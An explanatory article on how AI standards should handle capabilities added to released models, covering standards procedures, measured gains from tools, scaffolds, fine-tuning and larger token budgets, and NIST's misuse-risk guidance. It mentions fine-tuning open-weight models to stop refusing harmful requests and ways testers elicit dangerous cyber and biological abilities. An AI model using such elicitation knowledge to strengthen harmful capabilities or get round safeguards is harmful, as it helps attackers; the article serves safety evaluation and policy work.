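# What AI standards should not publish about adding capabilities to released models

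## What are AI standards, and how can a model gain abilities after its release?

An AI standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions for artificial intelligence systems. Companies and regulators rely on standards so that they do not have to decide again, for each product, what a word means or how a laboratory should run a test. AI models pose a difficulty for safety standards that most products do not, because a model can gain abilities after it has been tested. A developer tests a model in the form it releases. Other people then connect the model to tools, run it inside their own software or train it further, and it may then complete tasks that it failed in the developer's tests.

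Suppose a standard for testing AI models requires testers to examine a model with added tools as well as on its own. The standard must then specify which tools. It could say only "tools that users are likely to add". It could list types of tool, such as web search or a program that runs code. Or it could name the software, settings and instructions that drew the best results out of earlier models. With the vaguest wording, two laboratories can both follow the standard and still get results that nobody can compare. The most exact wording avoids this problem, but it also gives every reader a guide to making a model stronger, whatever they want the stronger model for. The right level of detail therefore depends partly on who reads standards and how early they read them.

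### Kinds of standard, and how they become binding

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), published by the US government's standards agency, NIST, defines a standard as a text that people have agreed on by consensus and a recognised body has approved, and that sets out rules, guidance or characteristics for many people to apply repeatedly. The definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, an older vocabulary guide from the two large international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. Consensus matters here because people have to read a text before they can agree to it.

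*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) sorts AI standards by purpose, following a scheme by Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann. Terminology standards define shared terms. Process and management standards set out how an organisation should operate, including how it identifies risks and who is responsible for them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is one example. Measurement and product-testing standards, which Fort treats as one group, specify how to measure a property of a system and what result is good enough. Interface and networking standards govern how separate systems exchange data, such as the format a model uses to send a calculation to a calculator.

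The problem of the tools clause affects some of these groups much more than others. Defining "tool" doesn't make anyone's model more capable. A management standard can require a company to consider what its customers might add without describing any specific addition. Testing standards are the most difficult, because other laboratories need a description they can follow to repeat a test. Interface standards usually aim to make tools easier for everyone to add, by setting a common format for connecting them. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) argues that AI now reaches users through a chain of separate parties, including data providers, model developers, fine-tuners and deployers, and that standards should settle which party handles what and how the parts fit together. On that view, changing a model after its developer has finished with it is ordinary commerce,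 which standards exist to support.

Organisations mostly adopt standards by choice. Fort explains that a standard gains legal force when lawmakers refer to it in regulation, and a contract can have a similar effect between two companies. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. Fort also mentions a Chinese draft standard with specific tests that a generative model must pass before registration. When a legal duty depends on a standard, vague wording causes problems for everyone, so Fort considers technically specific standards crucial for assessing compliance objectively. The pressure to include exact detail therefore probably grows with a standard's legal force.

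NIST's plan leans somewhat the other way, favouring performance-based standards, which state an outcome and leave the method open. An outcome-based version of the tools clause might require testers to show that they came close to the most a model can do, using tools they chose themselves. This wording would reveal little about how to do that. But someone would still have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough, and would want to know what enough effort looks like in practice.

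### Who reads a draft before publication

ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which Fort regards as the most active and best established body in the field. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. Participating members must vote on the committee's drafts, while observing members mainly follow the work. ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, and Fort counted 39 and 26 in August 2024. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, circulated in September 2025, gives the latest figures: 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 individual experts. Procedures differ between standards bodies, but the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, finds the same six broad stages in all of them.

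At ISO, the tools clause would begin as part of a proposal. Participating members have three months to vote on whether to start the work. A simple majority must approve, and at least five members must actively support the project and nominate experts. Fort points out that the committee does not set its own agenda and depends on such proposals to show that the market needs a standard.

A working group then writes the text, and the clause has fewer readers at this stage than at any other. The group's members act as independent experts, not as delegates of their countries, and they write successive working drafts until they are satisfied. According to an ISO handbook for experts, ISO (2020), they can share these drafts on a common electronic platform. The ISO page for SC 42 offers working documents only to people with a user account.

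After that, the text can quickly reach many more people. The working group passes it to the parent committee, which may send it to all participating members as a committee draft for comment and a vote (the 2020 handbook treats this stage as optional). ISO's page lists more than 70 other committees with access to SC 42's documents, including those for railways, cinematography, and lifts and escalators. It also lists outside organisations in liaison, from Consumers International to the World Trade Organization, and the committee's business plan describes liaisons as reviewing documents. Three of these organisations, including the European Parliament, take part at working-group level.

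In the enquiry stage, which comes next, ISO's central secretariat sends the draft International Standard to every ISO member body for voting and comment. This lasts three months according to ISO's general account, or 12 weeks according to its *stage codes*. The national bodies make the text available to the widest possible range of stakeholders in their countries and base their votes on the comments they receive. The draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Members then have two months to vote yes or no on a final draft under the same thresholds. If it passes, ISO publishes the standard.

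A very large number of people may have read the clause about tools by the time the standard is published, and ISO's procedure calls for this. A committee that decides to remove a sentence during the final vote can take it out of the standard but not out of the copies that national bodies sent out months earlier. The working group is the last stage at which leaving out a dangerous detail does much good, and even there the readers are volunteers from many countries and employers.

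The interval between a draft's circulation and its publication can be long. In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) extended the timetable for an amendment to its terminology standard to 36 months, with consultation on the committee draft due in October 2025 and publication in October 2026. On that schedule national bodies would have the text a full year before publication, even for a document about concepts and definitions. Committee papers can also become public. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), a numbered internal paper, is readable on a server of the Indian standards body. It records decisions and contains nothing sensitive, so it is weak evidence about draft standards. But it suggests that requiring an ISO user account does little to restrict access once a paper has reached dozens of national organisations with their own websites.

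Publishing a standard can reduce the number of people who can read it for free. ISO and IEC earn income from selling their standards, and Fort notes that most of the texts are behind a paywall. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee of SC 42, records that in April 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make an exception for its terminology standard and release it for free. There is a separate dispute over whether the public has a right to read standards that the law relies on. The paywall has little value as a safeguard because it keeps out students and small firms but admits anyone who pays.

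Fort gives five years as the typical interval between revisions of a standard, though a committee may start one whenever it chooses. An exact list of tools may be out of date as a test within a year or two, and people could use it to cause harm before the next revision.

NIST works in the open from an early stage. For its 2024 plan, it asked the public for information in December 2023 and received more than 65 comments on AI standards. It released a draft in April 2024, received 57 public comments, and published the final version free of charge that July. The plan is a policy document, not a technical standard, so the speed of the two procedures is not quite comparable. But an open draft does not go first to a circle of account holders, so its authors have to decide what to leave out before anyone outside the agency and its partners has commented on it.

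Detail can also end up outside a standard's main text. NIST expects standards to need accompanying materials, such as datasets, benchmarks, reference implementations and guidance on putting them into practice. Even if a committee keeps its clause about tools deliberately general, a reference implementation could supply the software, settings and instructions.

### How a released model gains abilities

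Post-deployment enhancement is any technique that increases a model's abilities after its release. A county archive that uses a language model to transcribe and index old letters would be a harmless setting for illustrating the main techniques.

- **A tool** is an outside program or service that the model can call on. The archive connects the model to its catalogue, and the model can now look up whether a name in a letter belongs to a known family.
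- **Scaffolding** is software around a model that splits up tasks, stores memory, calls tools and feeds the results back. With it the model can work through 4,000 scanned letters overnight, keep a list of doubtful readings and return to them after it has seen more of the same handwriting. A model that runs in this way, taking many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one, is usually called an agent.
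- **A prompting method** is a way of wording the request. The archivist puts three finished transcriptions ahead of the new letter, or asks the model to settle the date before it attempts the text.
- **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of data. The archive trains the model on several hundred letters by one clerk, and it then copes with that clerk's abbreviations.

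Only fine-tuning changes the model itself. The other techniques leave the model as it was on the day of release and add abilities through what surrounds it, so a developer's test of the model alone can miss them. How much each technique adds varies with the model and the task. In a discussion of how difficult it is to find the upper limits of a model's capabilities, *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists the potential for tools to extend a system's functions as one reason safe deployment is hard.

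A company's control over a released model depends a good deal on where the model runs. Many companies keep their models on their own servers, so customers send requests and receive answers without ever holding the model. The company can then refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns, decide who may fine-tune the model and on what data, or withdraw it altogether. These controls let it respond if someone publishes a technique that turns out to be dangerous. The company still doesn't see everything, because a customer's scaffolding may run on the customer's own computers and show the company only a stream of separate requests.

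An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall or centrally correct them. The archive could fine-tune such a model on its own machine without asking permission, which is a real benefit when it holds private letters, but another user could fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. This matters for the committee's tools clause because a method published years after a model's release still works on every copy that people have kept.

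Testers use the same techniques for elicitation, which means getting a model to do as much as it can, so that users do not later get more from it than the test result suggested. If the archive wanted to know whether a model could ever read its worst-damaged letters, it would try the catalogue, the scaffolding, the worked examples and perhaps some fine-tuning before it gave up. If it succeeded, a full account of its method would give other testers a procedure to follow, but however it was worded, it would also teach readers how to add the ability to a model.

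Publishing an account of how testers brought out an ability is harmless when the ability concerns damaged letters. When the ability is dangerous, the account becomes an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The better a testing standard describes its methods, the more this risk applies to it. Some testers therefore don't publish. According to the same OECD article, certain evaluations, particularly those that involve national security, may be open only to government bodies with the authority to handle sensitive information. A standards committee with members from 49 countries cannot withhold publication under its ordinary procedure, and it may have to write its clause about tools without seeing the results that would show which tools matter most.

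## How much do tools, agent software and fine-tuning add to a released model?

Most published evidence on the size of these gains concerns harmless abilities such as arithmetic, programming and puzzle-solving. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made what seems to be the first systematic estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Their term, "post-training enhancements", is slightly broader than "post-deployment enhancements" because it includes work that a developer does before release.

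The paper sorts the techniques into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data. Solution choice means having the model produce several answers and picking one, for instance by majority vote. Data enhancements provide more or better material for fine-tuning, for instance by cleaning up a collection of scientific papers without losing the equations.

### A common unit for different gains

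These techniques are hard to compare because researchers test them on different tasks, and a ten-point gain on a mathematics test may not equal a ten-point gain on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each gain into an equivalent increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and an enhancement then raises its score on some test. Let C′ be the compute needed to reach the higher score without the enhancement, by training a bigger model. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have, and a gain of 1 means that it had no effect on the score.

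Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, against 1.5 × 10²² for Toolformer. If the two models had scored the same, the gain, C′/C, would be about 20, but Toolformer scored higher, so the gain is more than 20.

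The extra training took roughly 10¹⁹ operations, or about 0.1% of the original training compute. This estimate assumes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The training ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 262 million tokens. The gain varied a lot between tasks. It was above 7 on a group of question-answering tests, measured against a different large model, but Toolformer didn't improve significantly on translation even though it had a translation tool.

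Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they could measure had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Prompting methods needed no training. Some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model. In one, a model writes 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it picks the one most likely to be right. The gain was above 26, and setting this up took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer took around 200 times as much compute.

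These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, often from researchers who were presenting a new technique and had chosen the tests. Many of the figures are lower bounds. Toolformer and GPT-3 also differ in design and training data, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. A huge gain can mean that more training barely helps on a particular test. One of the higher figures, above 3,900, is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It comes from human preference ratings, which the developers had trained the model to score well on, and the same model gained little or nothing on many ordinary language tests.

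Some of the gains also shrank when recalculated. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of about 9 on several tests with Google's PaLM models, but Davidson and colleagues got much lower estimates with more recent models. One reason is that Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was.

The effect of combining enhancements is even harder to estimate. Multiplying the separate gains would soon give absurd totals, so Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns, but they found few studies that could settle the question. The developers of AlphaCode, a programming model, reported results as they added six techniques one at a time. The share of problems that a one-billion-parameter version could solve rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps lowered the score. The total gain was around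 6, which is useful but far less than six successful techniques would give if their effects multiplied.

The unit often can't be used for agents. A bare language model can't browse a website or operate laboratory equipment, however much compute went into training it, so C′ does not exist. Later researchers have mostly compared scores directly.

### The same model in two kinds of test software

By 2026 the models were far stronger, but the software around them could still change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

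The difference came mainly from the harness, the scaffolding in which a tester runs a model. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had written. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter, and the adapter run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness. Two settings lower, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at the maximum setting.

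The model itself also mattered. TNW criticises news coverage, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because the earlier score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had already found why the harness made such a difference. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC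 Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so the standard harness had removed something ordinary users have, and it would be a stretch to say that restoring it added an ability to Astra. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, which tests every company's models under the same conditions. But a safety tester who used only that harness would have reported a score more than 35 points below what a customer could get by following OpenAI's normal advice.

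### When a better scaffold adds little

Elaborate agent software does not always beat a simple loop. The research organisation METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial coding agents by measuring the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant difference for either model it tried.

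With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code did better than METR's simple loop in 50.7% of resamplings of the data, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex did better than another METR scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR suggests that these products are mostly built for people who check in on the work, whereas its tests run without a user. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, even though no user was there to reply.

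METR compared one competent scaffold with another, so its result does not imply that a model would do as well with no scaffold. On other tasks, the choice between competent scaffolds can matter. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general office-style tasks that need web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, but only 4 to 6 points for GPT-5.5.

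Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. The 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. One of the three scaffolds also had slightly different tools, so its design may not explain the whole gap.

A very small change to agent software can sometimes raise a model's scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A short script then restated the goal and had the agent continue. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its settings, while results on a set of command-line tasks changed only slightly, with no consistent direction. The new version also used more tokens, so the gain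 may come partly from the extra tokens rather than the wording.

The person adding a scaffold may not need to design it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on problems about what other people know, believe or want. In all 72 runs, the weaker model did better with a scaffold than without one. Gains were smaller when the model receiving the scaffold was stronger, because it had fewer mistakes to correct and a clumsy scaffold could spoil answers it already got right.

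These four experiments changed the software but not the models' parameters. The 2023 estimates for fine-tuning remain informative, though they describe old models. In one case, a model wrote programming puzzles, solved them and trained on the solutions that worked. This produced a gain above 22 and used about 0.04% of the original training compute. In another, a small model trained on detailed explanations from larger ones, for a gain of about 10. That method can't improve the strongest models, because it needs a better model as the teacher.

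### Letting a model work for longer

A user can also get more out of a model by paying for it to run longer. Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task, and for years the cap made little difference because agents got stuck long before they reached it. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, as AISI reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

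AISI's later work, *More compute, more capability*, estimates the longest cyber task, measured in a skilled person's time, that a model can complete with a success rate of at least 80%. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

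Cyber tasks are a favourable case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks and measured how much the models improved with larger budgets than other testers typically allow.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
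|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because testers already allow generous token budgets there. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is small, yet a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and help little when it can't tell whether an answer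 is right.

The two larger gains in the table are also uncertain. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely from model to model. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each submission was right, which most users can't do. But the researchers deliberately used simple methods and did not tune them to each benchmark, so a determined user might well do better.

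AISI finds that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, while *AI4AI at Test-Time* shows the opposite pattern. The two results are compatible because a scaffold that corrects simple mistakes helps less when a model makes few of them, whereas a large budget is most useful to a model that can stay on task for hours.

### Cheap gains and tests at release

Improving a released model can cost far less than training one, so more organizations can do it. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Fine-tuning at 0.1% of that cost would come to $50,000, and at 0.01% to $5,000. Only a few companies can afford $50 million, but a university department or a small firm can afford either of the fine-tuning sums, and a scaffold adds no training cost. Governments that try to control advanced AI by monitoring for very large training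 runs would not detect these improvements.

Adding capabilities can take a lot of labor as well as compute. One of the least compute-intensive techniques in the 2023 survey used about 0.001% of the training compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning by hand, which must have taken thousands of hours. A higher benchmark score also doesn't necessarily mean the model is more useful for a harmful project. Still, far more people can add something to a model than could have trained it.

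A test at release can understate what a model will later do, because testers are limited to the tools, scaffolds and budgets available at the time. Other people may invent a better scaffold the following year, and as tokens get cheaper, hobbyists will be able to afford budgets that were extravagant for a testing laboratory. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a company's danger threshold lies between those figures, the same model would test below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

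Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating even that result as a lower bound. They add that a developer could need less caution if it monitors how customers use the model and intervenes when someone adds a dangerous ability. This works for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor and intervene in this way after release, so much more depends on the test before release.

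### The safety buffer

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures, such as limiting who can use a model, at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous. Later enhancements could then raise the model's abilities without taking them past the dangerous level. One way to create this buffer is to set a low bar for passing a dangerous task. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks.

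The buffer is a sensible idea, but nobody knows how large it should be. Davidson and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the total gain from enhancements has a ceiling, how fast returns diminish as people combine them, and how quickly new ones appear. The measurements from 2026 have not resolved these uncertainties. If a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours, a buffer based on AISI's sevenfold rise, from 2 to 14 hours, would mean introducing the protections when the model can reliably complete tasks that take an expert about 70 minutes. METR's comparison of scaffolds, taken alone, would justify almost no buffer.

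The factor of seven covers only one kind of change, a larger token budget, and AISI reports that the latest models did even better with more than 100 million tokens. A buffer wide enough for every possible improvement would restrict many models that never become dangerous. The problem is more manageable for a hosted model, because the developer can test it again after six months and the buffer has to last only until then. The buffer for an open-weight model has to cover whatever anyone invents for as long as people keep copies.

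The size of the buffer also depends on how hard the testers tried. A laboratory that used good tools and 50 million tokens per task has already found much of the gain that a laboratory with a basic harness would leave for users to discover. If both apply the same buffer, the second laboratory's model has much less protection. To put a number on the buffer, a standards committee would therefore have to say how testers should bring out a model's abilities, the detail it was hesitating to publish in its clause about tools.

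## What do published AI standards already say about added abilities and harmful uses?

NIST has already written something close to the committee's clause about tools. Its AI 800-1 guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, advise developers on preventing deliberate misuse of powerful AI models, including how testers should strengthen a model before judging it and which harmful uses to consider. NIST published the first draft in 2024 and the second in January 2025. According to the Federal Register notice, the second draft added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and the other on cyberattacks.

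NIST's guidelines on misuse risk are voluntary, and NIST may never finish them. It wrote them under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked a few days after the second draft appeared. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March 2025, and the guidelines' status since then is unclear. A March 2026 update to Werner's news article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the project as active, but only "as of August 14, 2025".

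NIST defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. A model can therefore fall under NIST's guidelines even if the version its developer released can't do anything dangerous. NIST sets seven objectives for these models, such as measuring the risk of misuse before release. For each objective, it suggests practices, ways to carry them out, and records that a developer could keep. Developers may use other practices if they can explain why those work at least as well.

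### Strengthening a model before a test

The main text covers the subject in a single recommendation. Testers should "maximize model performance on evaluation tasks" by adjusting prompts, changing the scaffolding, fine-tuning the model or using other means. NIST specifies no prompts, software or training data and sets no minimum effort. If an attacker could put more resources into the model than the testers did, the testers should account for the gap when they interpret their results.

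That gap can be large, as the UK AI Security Institute's experiments with token budgets showed, but NIST offers no way to calculate it. NIST acknowledges in the cyber appendix that testers can't reproduce everything attackers and security researchers will try after release, and that better methods for estimating the effect of those attempts are still needed.

NIST also suggests a "margin of safety", similar to the safety buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed, partly because attackers may learn how to "misuse or augment the model after it is deployed". The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks, but NIST gives no figure for it.

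The appendix on chemistry and biology is more specific about tools. NIST suggests testing models with the tools that human experts typically use, such as literature search, bioinformatics software, specialised scientific models and interfaces to laboratory equipment. A biologist would learn little from this list. NIST also reports that in joint US and UK pilot studies, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python code and use bioinformatics packages. It mentions longer reasoning and repeated attempts as ways to improve a model's performance, again without giving settings or amounts.

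Some of the most detailed advice in this appendix is about uplift studies, which measure how much a model increases people's chance of completing a task by comparing participants who have the model with others who don't. NIST recommends choosing participants whose expertise matches that of the attackers in question, and testing their skill beforehand instead of relying on their own account. Participants should have time to get used to the model and practise writing prompts. Researchers should look closely at the best performers, since a few people who gain a great deal may be a serious risk even when the average gain is small. Laboratory studies should last long enough for several attempts at each task, because participants usually improve a lot after failing at first.

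These instructions are quite procedural, but they describe how to run a fair experiment, which needn't involve anything dangerous. NIST says developers usually find it better to test a model on a "safe proxy", a harmless task that requires similar skills, than on producing a dangerous agent.

The cyber appendix comes closest to a procedure for strengthening a model. Testers keep two separate sets of tasks, one for development and one for the final test. On the development tasks, they try different agent designs and prompts and read the transcripts to see why the agent failed. They then use the best-performing scaffold in the final test. The separation matters because a scaffold tuned on the test tasks could score well on them without being much use for anything else.

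NIST adds that testers should give the agent tools comparable to those of a human expert, including a debugger, a file editor and a web browser. If the transcripts show an agent trying to use a tool it doesn't have, testers can install it in advance. They should also tell the agent at the start which tools are available.

Someone who wanted to make a model better at attacking computers could follow the same steps. But the steps are ordinary trial and error, and a person capable of building an agent would probably take them without advice from a standards agency. NIST describes how to look for a good scaffold but doesn't supply one. It cites research to support its claim that tailored agents can perform much better, and a reader looking for a working method would probably learn more from that research than from the guidelines.

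### Harmful uses

NIST uses the term "threat profile" for what many security specialists call a threat model. A profile describes who might misuse a model, which harmful task the model could help with, how the person would use it and how this would lead to harm. NIST recommends that developers write these profiles before training a model, break each one into the chain of tasks an attacker would have to complete, and identify where the model would help. It recommends that they then estimate how likely and how severe the harm in each profile would be, given the tools an attacker already has.

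The main text applies this method to broad categories of harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyberattacks; and sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. A developer has to supply the specifics within each category.

The chemical and biological appendix separates states from other attackers and describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can compare them by their scientific skill, time, access to materials and ability to use AI models. That ability includes building tools for a model, fine-tuning it on private data and getting around its safeguards, so NIST treats the ability to strengthen a model as part of what makes an attacker dangerous.

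NIST gives three example scenarios, each one sentence long. They differ in whether the agent is already known or newly designed, and in whether it spreads from person to person. NIST describes the barriers an attacker would face as technical, operational or motivational. A model might reduce a technical barrier by helping someone troubleshoot laboratory work, but it can't provide a building or equipment. It might also weaken a motivational barrier, for instance by making a complicated project seem manageable. Developers decide which scenarios need detailed study by weighing the severity of the harm, the difference a model would make and the likelihood that models will overcome the barriers.

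A table at the end of the appendix sorts abilities into seven categories. NIST rates one as having many legitimate uses, four as having important legitimate uses but serious potential for harm, and two as predominantly harmful. Reading and combining scientific literature is in the first group, and evading biosecurity controls is in the last. Each category includes a few example tasks, described in short phrases. This table is probably the most sensitive part of the guidelines because it shows which stages of an attack a model might assist. But it names the stages without explaining how to complete them, and anyone who had seriously considered such an attack would already know they exist.

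Cyberattacks are common enough for NIST to build on existing records of them. NIST groups attackers by motive and sophistication, from states and criminal gangs to "hacktivists" with ideological aims, and points developers to the public catalogues of attack methods that defenders already use. A model could increase the harm by automating slow work so that the same attackers carry out more attacks, by raising the success rate of each attack, or by making attacks possible for people who lack the skill today.

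NIST gives a worked example of how a model could add to existing harm. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attacker spends on each operation, each operation takes 0.8 times as long, and the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If harm rises in proportion, the model adds 25% to the existing harm from that kind of attack. NIST warns that the relationship is unlikely to be so simple. Additional targets may be harder to break into, which would make the increase smaller, while faster attacks might attract more attackers and make it larger.

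This calculation helps a developer decide how much protection a model needs. An attacker gains nothing from it.

### Sharing results with other people

Under its seventh objective, NIST recommends that developers publish regular reports on misuse risk. Developers should describe their test methods and results in these reports, in as much detail as they can disclose "without introducing risks to public safety". They should also describe their safeguards, as long as doing so doesn't make them ineffective.

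NIST encourages developers to share threat profiles with other companies and the public so that everyone can build on the same knowledge. A footnote adds that wide sharing may be inappropriate when a profile contains classified or highly sensitive information. The chemical and biological appendix is more cautious, and recommends deciding case by case what to share, perhaps after consulting the government. It gives examples of what developers might publish and what they might share only with a limited group.

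The examples for publication include the general framework for creating scenarios, broad categories of attacker, the factors used to set priorities and how a developer chose its experts. The examples for restricted sharing include detailed scenarios, risk estimates for specific scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm and information about particular pathogens. NIST largely follows this division in its own appendix, which contains a framework and broad categories but names no pathogen. It suggests that developers work with government agencies, which can privately supply more precise threat profiles.

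NIST also recommends considering how separate pieces of information "might be combined to cause harm". A developer would find this hard to do alone, because it can't know what other developers are about to publish.

NIST is more open about cyber risk. It suggests that developers publish their full method and the resulting risk estimates where possible, so that security experts can challenge the assumptions. If an analysis is too sensitive to publish whole, a description of its method and data sources would still be useful. Following the two appendices, developers might share a risk estimate for a specific biological scenario only with a limited group, but would publish an estimate for a type of cyberattack unless they had a reason not to.

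NIST's advice on record-keeping creates a more serious problem than anything in its descriptions of misuse. NIST suggests that developers document each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it", including the prompts and settings. It then recommends that they share at least that much detail with other developers and companies in the supply chain, "as appropriate". A company that followed this advice after a successful cyber evaluation would produce a document explaining how to get the best attack performance from its model, even though NIST's guidelines contain no such instructions.

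The cyber appendix adds to this pressure. To help laboratories compare results, NIST suggests reporting supporting evidence such as ablation experiments, in which testers remove one technique at a time to find out how much it contributed. The results help other testers decide what to copy, but they would also save an attacker the effort of finding out which additions matter.

NIST's exceptions for public safety cover such cases. But NIST gives developers little help in deciding when an exception applies, apart from the examples in the chemical and biological appendix. Companies could use this wording to justify their choices, whether they want to look transparent or hide weak testing.

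### Monitoring after release

The institute within NIST that wrote AI 800-1 is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In March 2026 it published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

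The report divides monitoring into six categories, each with a question. For security, the question is whether the system is "secure against attacks and misuse". The other categories cover whether a system works as intended, runs consistently, serves its users well, complies with the rules and benefits society. Rao and colleagues also list gaps, barriers and open questions, including how often to monitor a system and how to balance automatic checks with human ones.

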